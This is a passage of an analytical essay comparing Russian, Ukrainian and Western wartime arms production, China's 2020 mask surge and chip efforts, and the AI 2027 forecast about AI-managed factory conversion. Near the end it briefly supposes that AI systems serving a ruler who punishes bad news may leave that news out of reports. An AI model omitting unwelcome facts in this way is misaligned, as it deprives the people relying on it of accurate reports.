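| Tanks | 123 | 387 | 3.1 times |
| Other armoured vehicles | 585 | 1,409 | 2.4 times |
| Artillery pieces | 45 | 112 | 2.5 times |
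| Multiple rocket launchers | 15 | 38 | 2.5 times |
| Short-range air defence systems | 9 | 27 | 3 times |
| Longer-range air defence systems | 6 | 12 | 2 times |
| Lancet attack drones | 93 | 535 | 5.8 times |

These figures are estimates, not factory counts. The researchers worked out what equipment Russian units should have and how much they had lost, and assumed that the army had replaced all the losses. If some units were short of tanks, which seems likely, the figures are too high.

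Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a London defence institute, estimated early in 2024 that about 80 per cent of the tanks and other armoured vehicles were old ones that Russia had taken out of storage and repaired. If the share is the same for tanks alone, 387 tanks a quarter works out to about 300 new ones a year. Soviet factories built more than that in a week in 1942, though a modern tank is far more complicated. Refurbishment equips an army quickly, but it can't continue once the usable hulls run out.

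Even so, the Kiel Institute judged Russian arms production strong in 2025. In *Fit for war by 2030?*, Burilkov, Bushnell and colleagues found that Russia was outproducing Germany, France, Britain and Poland in several kinds of weapon, and that European production would have to rise about fivefold to tilt the balance decisively. According to Aris's *Russia's military production goes into surplus* (2025), the institute reported in September 2025 that Russia was making more than the war required.

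Missile and drone production has grown since then. In October 2026 Ukrainian military intelligence estimated that Russia was making about 110 ballistic missiles and 10,000 drones a month, according to NV's *Russia's missile stockpile steady at pre-autumn levels despite wave of strikes*. Katola (2026), in *Russia replaces its missiles as fast as it fires them*, reports a Russian order of more than 100,000 drones for 2026, which is consistent with that estimate. Ukrainian intelligence has an interest in making the threat look serious to Ukraine's allies, but the scale of Russian attacks makes these numbers plausible.

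Drones are probably the best evidence that Russia can expand production quickly without relying on what it inherited from the Soviet Union. In 2022 it was buying long-range attack drones from Iran. It then began making them at Alabuga, a special economic zone in Tatarstan that already had prepared sites. Russia took about four years to go from importing these drones to making them in very large numbers.

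Inkstick's *Can Russia Keep Up its Military Spending?* describes research by the Kyiv School of Economics showing that Russian arms makers still rely on foreign suppliers and on civilian firms that no government has sanctioned. Russia's reserve fund also fell from 6.5 per cent of GDP at the start of the invasion to 1.8 per cent in April 2025, according to Kiel Institute figures reported in RazomUA's *Stability Fund — from 6.5% of GDP to 1.8%*.

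### Ukraine and its suppliers

Ukraine expanded drone production at least as quickly as Russia did. In December 2023 President Zelensky promised that the country would make a million drones in 2024, and officials later reported about 2.2 million. Most were small, cheap machines that an operator flies into a nearby target, so the total isn't comparable with the 10,000 much larger drones Russia makes each month, though Russia also makes small drones in huge numbers. Hundreds of private Ukrainian firms, many of them start-ups, assembled their drones largely from Chinese parts.

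Ukraine was much slower with shells. Axe writes in *Ukraine Solved Its Artillery Problem* (2026) that two years earlier the country made very few, all in old Soviet calibres, and depended on its allies for the better 155-millimetre ones. It now makes about half of the roughly one million shells it needs each year. An executive at the German arms company Rheinmetall put the share at over half, according to Militarnyi's *Domestic Production Supplies Over 50% of Ukraine's Artillery Shells* (2026).

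Comparisons of Russian and Western shell production often set the Russian total of 7 million against Western figures that cover only 155-millimetre shells. The Russian total includes 2.3 million mortar rounds, 800,000 rounds for tanks and infantry fighting vehicles, and 500,000 rockets, so the 3.4 million howitzer shells are a fairer figure to compare.

| Howitzer shells a year | Around the start of the war | Latest figure |
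| --- | --- | --- |
| Russia | under 400,000 | 3.4 million made in 2025 |
| European Union | 300,000 to 400,000 | capacity of 2 million planned for the end of 2025 |
| United States | about 170,000 | about 480,000, at the 2025 rate |
| Ukraine | very few | about 500,000 in 2026 |

The early European figure comes from Abramovych's *NATO will increase artillery shell production to 4 million a year*. The early Russian figure is an upper limit, because the 400,000 rounds made in 2021 were of all types. The European plan is for capacity, which factories don't always use in full. If they did, Ukraine and its main suppliers would together make about 3 million shells a year, not far behind Russia. But the European Union and the United States have economies many times larger than Russia's, so they were clearly making much less effort.

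Western states were also slower than Russia to expand production. In March 2023 the European Union promised Ukraine a million shells within a year, and by the deadline it had delivered about half of them. The US Army had doubled its production to about 28,000 shells a month by late 2023, but it was making only about 40,000 in 2025, when it had hoped to reach 100,000. Wolff, Burilkov and colleagues found in *Fit for war in decades* that Germany did not meaningfully increase its weapons orders for a year and a half after the invasion. Much of Germany's delay was therefore in deciding to place orders, since factories could hardly expand without them.

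### What regime type explains

Russia and the countries supplying Ukraine differ in regime type, in the arms industries they inherited, and in whether they are at war. Comparing Russia with a supplier such as Germany can't separate the effects of these differences, but adding Ukraine to the comparison makes it possible to separate them a little.

Ukraine and Germany both had elected governments when Russia invaded, and Germany was far richer. Ukraine mobilized on the first day, while Germany took eighteen months to order many more weapons. Regime type can't explain this difference, but the attack on Ukraine can. Much of the contrast between Russia and western Europe probably has a similar cause, since supplying someone else's war is much less urgent than fighting one's own. European companies also didn't want to build production lines that might be useless after a ceasefire, and governments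 at peace were slow to offer them long contracts.

Comparing Russia with Ukraine comes closer to isolating regime type, because both countries are at war and both inherited Soviet arms plants. (Ukraine has not held a national election since the invasion, because its law forbids them under martial law.) Russia is well ahead in shells, whose explosives require large chemical works. Zayakin traces Russian production to a few big plants, including ones at Biysk and Dzerzhinsk, which Russia had before the war and Ukraine could not easily copy under missile attack. Ukraine has done as well or better in small drones, which a workshop can assemble from imported parts. This pattern fits differences in factories and production methods better than differences in government, though Russia is also much larger and Ukraine has had much foreign help.

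Regime type may have mattered more before the invasion. Russia had kept millions of shells, thousands of old tanks and some idle factories for three decades while most European democracies sold or scrapped theirs. That is consistent with Goldsmith's finding that democracies spend less on defence in peacetime. But South Korea, a democracy with a hostile neighbour, also kept large stocks of shells and reportedly lent the United States about half a million in 2023. Russia's stocks were partly left over from a Soviet army built to fight NATO, so they were as much a result of the Cold War as of Putin's government.

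## Whether the wartime evidence applies to China and AI

China is a one-party state, as the Soviet Union was, but private companies own most of its factories, as they did in Nazi Germany. Unlike either wartime dictatorship, it also has far more industry than any rival, making about 30 per cent of the world's manufactured goods by value, nearly twice the American share. China could therefore outbuild the United States even if its system of government contributed little.

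### How China differs from Germany and the Soviet Union

In some ways China's industrial position looks more like that of the United States in 1941. The International Federation of Robotics counted 295,000 new industrial robots in Chinese factories in 2024, more than half of the world total, and 34,000 in American ones. Many Chinese industries also have spare capacity. Its car factories could make far more cars than they sell, so China would have more factories to convert to making robots than the United States would.

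China's government steers the economy without running all of it. It owns the largest banks, the electricity grid and the telephone networks, and the Communist Party keeps committees inside private firms. After 2020 the state banks moved much of their new lending from property to industry. This is closer to how Nazi Germany rationed capital and steel than to how Gosplan, the Soviet planning agency, set output.

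Local governments do most of the public spending, and they compete with each other. Lin (2026), in *Forged in a Knife Fight*, reports that more than thirty provincial governments are backing rival AI companies, sometimes companies based in other provinces. Anhui's AI plan gives competition with other regions as the reason for investing. Lin thinks market forces drive Chinese AI as much as the state does. Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*, uses the term "managed pluralism". Germany's Gauleiters also pulled resources towards their own districts, but rivalry between Chinese provinces has a better record. It has produced strong industries such as electric cars, along with a lot of waste.

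China's main weakness is chipmaking. It can't yet make the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and ASML, the Dutch company that makes them, has never been allowed to sell it one. Japan was in a similar position with oil in 1941, and central control didn't make up for its lack of tankers.

China's recent history gives mixed support to the claim that centralized regimes decide faster. At the start of January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded a doctor for warning his colleagues about a new virus. The government confirmed on 20 January that people were infecting each other, and it sealed off the city three days later. For most of 2022 it kept up mass lockdowns against a variant that spread too easily for them to contain, then dropped them within weeks of street protests. China's leaders seem to act quickly once they have decided, but they can take a long time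 to admit a mistake, as Stalin did in 1941.

Tolerance of civilian sacrifice may matter less than it did in the 1940s. Chinese households consume about 40 per cent of national income, compared with over two thirds in the United States, so there is less consumption to cut. But China also invests about 40 per cent, and the government could move builders, cement and copper from housing to data centres without reducing household consumption.

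The other two claims are that centralized regimes reallocate resources faster and reach peak output earlier. These are easier to check against a case where China tried to do both quickly.

### Face masks in 2020

China's daily output of face masks rose twelvefold in February 2020. The figures come from the National Development and Reform Commission, the country's main planning agency, as reported in Xinhua's *China's daily mask output exceeds 70 million units* (2020) and *China's daily mask output exceeds 110 million units* (2020).

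| 2020 | Output, millions a day | Capacity, millions a day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 February | about 10 | about 21 |
| 25 February | 76 | 72 |
| 29 February | 116 | 110 |

The first row is worked out from the commission's statement, in China Daily, that output had grown 12 times and capacity 5.2 times since 1 February. (Output can exceed official capacity if factories run extra hours.)

At the start of the month the mask factories were running at less than half of capacity, because workers had gone home for the Lunar New Year and many could not travel back. Running the existing lines at full capacity multiplied output by 2.3, and adding new lines multiplied it by another 5.2. The restart was nearly complete by 11 February, when factories were using 94 per cent of capacity, according to Xinhua's *China's mask production capacity utilization rate reaches 94%* (2020). So most of the growth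 came from new capacity, which took less than three weeks to install.

That is extremely fast, and the state helped. Xinhua's *Mask production in China resumes 60% capacity* (2020) describes the industry ministry coordinating supplies of raw materials and key parts. The state oil company Sinopec built a plant for melt-blown fabric, the filter layer inside a mask, in about twelve days. But much of the policy worked through incentives, such as the cheap loans and lower electricity and gas charges that China Daily lists. Mask prices had soared, and thousands of private companies went into the business, including the car maker BYD. Local officials sometimes got in the way. In Dali, in the south-west, they seized a shipment of masks bound for Chongqing, which had more infections.

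China's head start in mask production also mattered. Xinhua's *Production of medical, daily necessities recovering steadily in China* (2020) calls China the world's largest mask producer, making over 20 million a day in normal times. ChinaFile's *Why Can't You Buy a Mask?* gives only about 10 million a day for 2019, but that was still half of world supply. China already had the firms that made the fabric, ear loops and mask machines. It also bought 730 million masks abroad between 24 January and 11 February, about 38 million a day, which was more than its own factories were making.

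The American response was much slower. On 22 January Michael Bowen, whose Texas company was one of the few still making masks in the United States, told the federal health department that he could restart four idle lines for N95 respirators, the tight-fitting masks that hospitals needed most. Officials didn't take up the offer. President Trump first invoked the Defense Production Act in mid-March and used it on 3M, the largest American maker of N95s, at the start of April. 3M raised its American output from roughly 20 million respirators a month before the pandemic to about 35 million in March and 95 million a month by the autumn.

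The contrast is smaller for N95s than for masks in general. At the end of February, China was making 1.66 million medical N95s a day, or about 50 million a month, for a population four times as large as America's. It had been making 600,000 N95s a day at the start of the month, so N95 output less than tripled while total mask output rose twelvefold, though officials may not have counted N95s the same way both times. N95s need more and better filter fabric, and the machines that make the fabric are hard to build quickly. China's enormous lead was in simple masks, which American companies had mostly stopped making years before.

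Taiwan is probably a better comparison than the United States, because it is a democracy that still had the relevant industries. Its government took control of all mask production at the end of January, paid for 60 new production lines and got machine-tool companies to work together to assemble them. Soldiers helped staff the factories. Output rose from about 1.9 million masks a day in January to about 10 million in March, around five times as many per person as China was making at the end of February. Taiwan's government gave orders much as China's did, and its machine-tool makers could carry them out. The American government had similar legal powers but used them late and had fewer factories to direct.

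### Two decades of trying to make chips

The Chinese state has wanted advanced chips for much longer than it wanted masks, with much less success. In 2014 it set up a national investment fund for the industry, which began with about 139 billion yuan (over $20 billion). The following year its Made in China 2025 programme led to a target of making, by 2020, 40 per cent of the chips the country used. The market researcher IC Insights put the share in 2020 at about 16 per cent, and Chinese-owned firms made only around 6 per cent.

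Some of the money went to people who could not make chips. In 2017 a district government in Wuhan backed Hongxin, a new company whose founders had no real experience in the industry. Hongxin promised to invest 128 billion yuan in advanced production. It hired a famous former research head of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, bought a Dutch lithography machine, and pledged the machine to a bank as security for a loan. The money ran out, the district took the company over in 2020, and it closed the following year without having made a chip commercially.

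Hongxin shows how competition between local governments can go wrong when officials can't judge what they are paying for. A district that wanted a chip plant had a strong incentive to believe anyone who offered one. But fraud and bad judgment don't explain most of the shortfall, since the better-run Chinese companies also struggled. They needed machines that had taken foreign suppliers decades to develop, and from 2019 the United States and its allies sold them fewer and fewer.

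The policy has had some successes. In 2023 Huawei began selling a phone with a fairly advanced chip that the Chinese company SMIC had made on older Dutch machines, and several Chinese firms now make AI chips. Central direction may yet produce an industry that the market would not have built. But the effort has taken twelve years so far, whereas the same government used many of the same methods, including loans and local rivalries, to get new face mask production lines running in under three weeks.

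### What has happened to AI 2027's forecast

*AI 2027* predicted that China's leader would commit to a national AI project in mid-2026. By December 2026 there was no public sign that he had. The government now controls some chip purchases and where leading researchers may travel, but it has not merged the AI companies or concentrated their computing power.

The nearest thing to pooled computing is a plan for a national grid, described in China Daily's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026). Gao Wen, who directs a state laboratory, said in July that a shared database now covers about 70 per cent of the country's computing resources. The database only lists the machines, so this figure isn't comparable to the scenario's 50 per cent. Gao expects selected companies to begin coordinating tasks over the next five years, and he thinks a grid that moves work freely between providers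 could take one or two decades. In the scenario, the companies are already splitting tasks between their data centres by the end of 2026.

Total computing power is easier to compare. Officials put China's AI computing capacity at 1,882 exaflops at the end of March, where an exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second. If they counted calculations in the 16-bit format usual for AI, as they did in earlier totals, this equals about 1.9 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. Kokotajlo and colleagues predicted the equivalent of 3 million for the middle of the year. Their guess about the total looks somewhat high but reasonable, though they seem to have been wrong so far about who would control it.

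China's large clusters are spread among many owners. The state-owned phone company China Mobile is building AI data centre parks that will each draw around a gigawatt, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). Two other companies plan to build a 100,000-chip cluster and say they will rent capacity to firms across industries, according to Global Times' *Chinese firms plan to build 100,000-GPU AI cluster* (2026). The zone in *AI 2027* has the equivalent of 2 million H100s by February 2027. The 100,000-chip cluster would be a twentieth of that size even if each of its chips were as good as an H100, which is unlikely.

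China has clearly directed chip purchases, but to build up its own chip industry. In the autumn of 2025, regulators told data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Those less than 30 per cent complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel their orders for them, according to a Reuters report in Free Malaysia Today's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025). The rule guarantees Chinese chipmakers customers, but it probably left China with less computing power in the short run. The government in *AI 2027* sends the best available chips to one project, whereas this policy made many projects give up better chips. Germany made a similar trade-off when it built synthetic fuel plants with steel it could have used for weapons.

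China has not pooled its AI researchers any more than it has pooled its chips. Lin describes Chinese AI companies paying millions to hire each other's staff, and a price war in which DeepSeek cut the price of its best model by 75 per cent. The Information's *China’s AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* reports that three well-known companies from other parts of the technology industry have since started building models from scratch. DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion in October 2026 in a round backed by Tencent, according to press reports collected in Peng's *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (2026). The Chinese government would probably not have let private investors put that much into DeepSeek if it had been about to nationalize the company.

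The Chinese government now treats leading AI specialists as national assets. In September 2026 it introduced exit bans for people it thinks endanger industrial or technological security (AFP, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026). Bloomberg reported that month that leading AI specialists at private companies had needed permission to travel since the start of the year, and that some executives' spouses and children now needed it too. China also made Meta undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a Chinese-founded AI company. An elected government would find it hard to stop engineers' families from travelling. But keeping researchers in the country doesn't make them work together, and some young specialists may respond by leaving early in their careers, before they are important enough for the government to stop them.

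The events in the forecast might still happen, but later than predicted. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's review of its own scenario, estimated that AI had advanced at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace during 2025. The scenario came out in April 2025, about 15 months before China's leader was supposed to act. At the slower pace, those 15 months would become about 23, moving his decision to around March 2027. AI progress in 2026 has been very fast, so the delay may be shorter. China could also have secretly begun sharing information between companies, though a data centre that draws two gigawatts would be hard to hide from satellites.

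Chinese AI companies still seem to be short of computing power. *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026) reports that in December 2026 the founder of one of them, MiniMax, rated his own new model 50 out of 100 and said that limited computing power had been the biggest constraint. A state that wanted one very strong model could have given MiniMax's chips to a competitor, or the reverse, but China has apparently preferred to let the companies compete.

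### Whether AI could make conversion five times faster

*AI 2027* assumes that superintelligent managers would convert factories about five times as fast as the countries of the Second World War did. American war production had the fastest of the wartime curves, taking about 2.4 years to climb from 10 to 90 per cent of its ceiling. At five times that speed, the climb would take just under six months. This is close to the scenario's schedule, in which companies start buying car factories early in 2028 and the factories produce robots in large numbers the same year. The schedule is therefore consistent with the assumption, though this is not evidence that the assumption is right.

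Whether a fivefold gain is possible depends on how much of the 2.4 years went on things that better managers could speed up. Let $p$ be that share of the time, and let $s$ be how many times faster AI makes it. The overall speed-up is then:

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Suppose 60 per cent of the time went on planning, training and waiting for parts ordered late, and AI makes all of this ten times faster while the other 40 per cent takes as long as before. The overall speed-up is then only 2.2 times, and the climb takes 13 months. Even if AI cut the 60 per cent to nothing, the speed-up would be 2.5 times. A fivefold speed-up requires $p$ to be at least 80 per cent, which would mean that pouring concrete, cutting metal and moving freight held up American factories for less than six months in total.

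There is some evidence that $p$ is high. In 1941, managers in Chelyabinsk set up the turret press about ten times as fast as usual without any AI. Junkers and its partners cut the hours needed to build a Ju 88 by 85 per cent in under two years, mostly by organizing the work better. An AI that could show each new worker exactly what to do might make a similar cut in weeks.

But a whole country can't do what one plant did with one press, because the Chelyabinsk managers got priority over everyone else and not every plant can have that. The American figure of 2.4 years already includes wartime urgency, so the fivefold gain would have to come on top of it.

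AI managers should help most where information and coordination limit production. They could find a substitute supplier in minutes, redesign a part to suit the machines a factory already has, and detect that one district is hoarding steel. They could also get more out of existing equipment. German factories in 1940 mostly ran one shift because they lacked skilled operators and foremen. In a similar shortage, AI instructions might let beginners staff a second shift safely.

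They would have much more trouble with shortages of machine tools, power equipment and chip plants. A buyer who orders a large power transformer today may wait more than two years for it. Much of that wait is time in a queue, so a government could move robot factories to the front, but other buyers would then wait longer. Making more transformers takes more special steel and more winding machines, which also have to be made in factories. AI could shorten each step, but the steps would still have to happen in order.

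Chip plants are perhaps the hardest case. *No Permits, No Fabs* (2021), by John VerWey of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares how long countries took to build them between 1990 and 2020. The average was about 740 days in the United States, 700 in China, 650 in Taiwan, 620 in South Korea and 580 in Japan. Most of these plants were built under elected governments, and the fastest countries were democracies that had built many of them. Permits explain some of the American delay, but a country without any permit requirements would still need well over a year to build a plant and more time to get it working properly.

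### Whether this would favour China

The best argument for a Chinese advantage is that political delays matter more if AI shortens everything except politics. If a government needed three extra months to win over courts, owners and local voters, that would add a tenth to the American wartime climb of about 29 months, but about half to a climb of under six months. If the number of robots were also doubling every year or faster, the country that skipped those three months would stay ahead.

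China would also have more for AI to organize. It has more machine tools, electricians and idle car plants than the United States, and it makes most of the world's rare-earth magnets, which robot motors need. If limits on information and coordination hold factories back, AI would help most where there are the most factories. The United States might not use its emergency powers in time, because robots multiplying in another country would seem less alarming than Pearl Harbor did. It was slow to act on masks in 2020 even though Americans were already dying, which is a bad sign.

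AI could also help a dictatorship with an old weakness, its lack of reliable information about industry. Gosplan could keep track of only a small part of the Soviet economy, and Speer's factory managers were afraid to tell him what they needed. An AI system that read sensors in every factory could track more of the economy without having to ask the managers. However, officials who falsify reports could learn to falsify sensor data too, and a ruler who punishes bad news may end up with AI systems that leave it out.

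However, the managers in this scenario are computer programs that run on chips. *AI 2027* gives both countries the same fivefold speed-up, but its China has only about a sixth as much computing power as the United States, so it would have fewer AI managers, or worse ones. China can't order ASML to sell it a lithography machine, and its efforts to make its own have been slow, even though the government has plenty of money and doesn't need to persuade voters. Until that changes, most of its extra factories would be short of chips, the scarcest part.

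This second argument seems stronger for the next few years, because China is clearly short of chips now and its leaders have not yet chosen to concentrate the ones they have. The first could become stronger if China learned to mass-produce advanced chips, or if chips stopped being the main limit once AI was good enough. Even then, most of China's advantage would come from its factories. Its form of government would contribute the months saved by not asking permission, minus any lost by discovering problems late.
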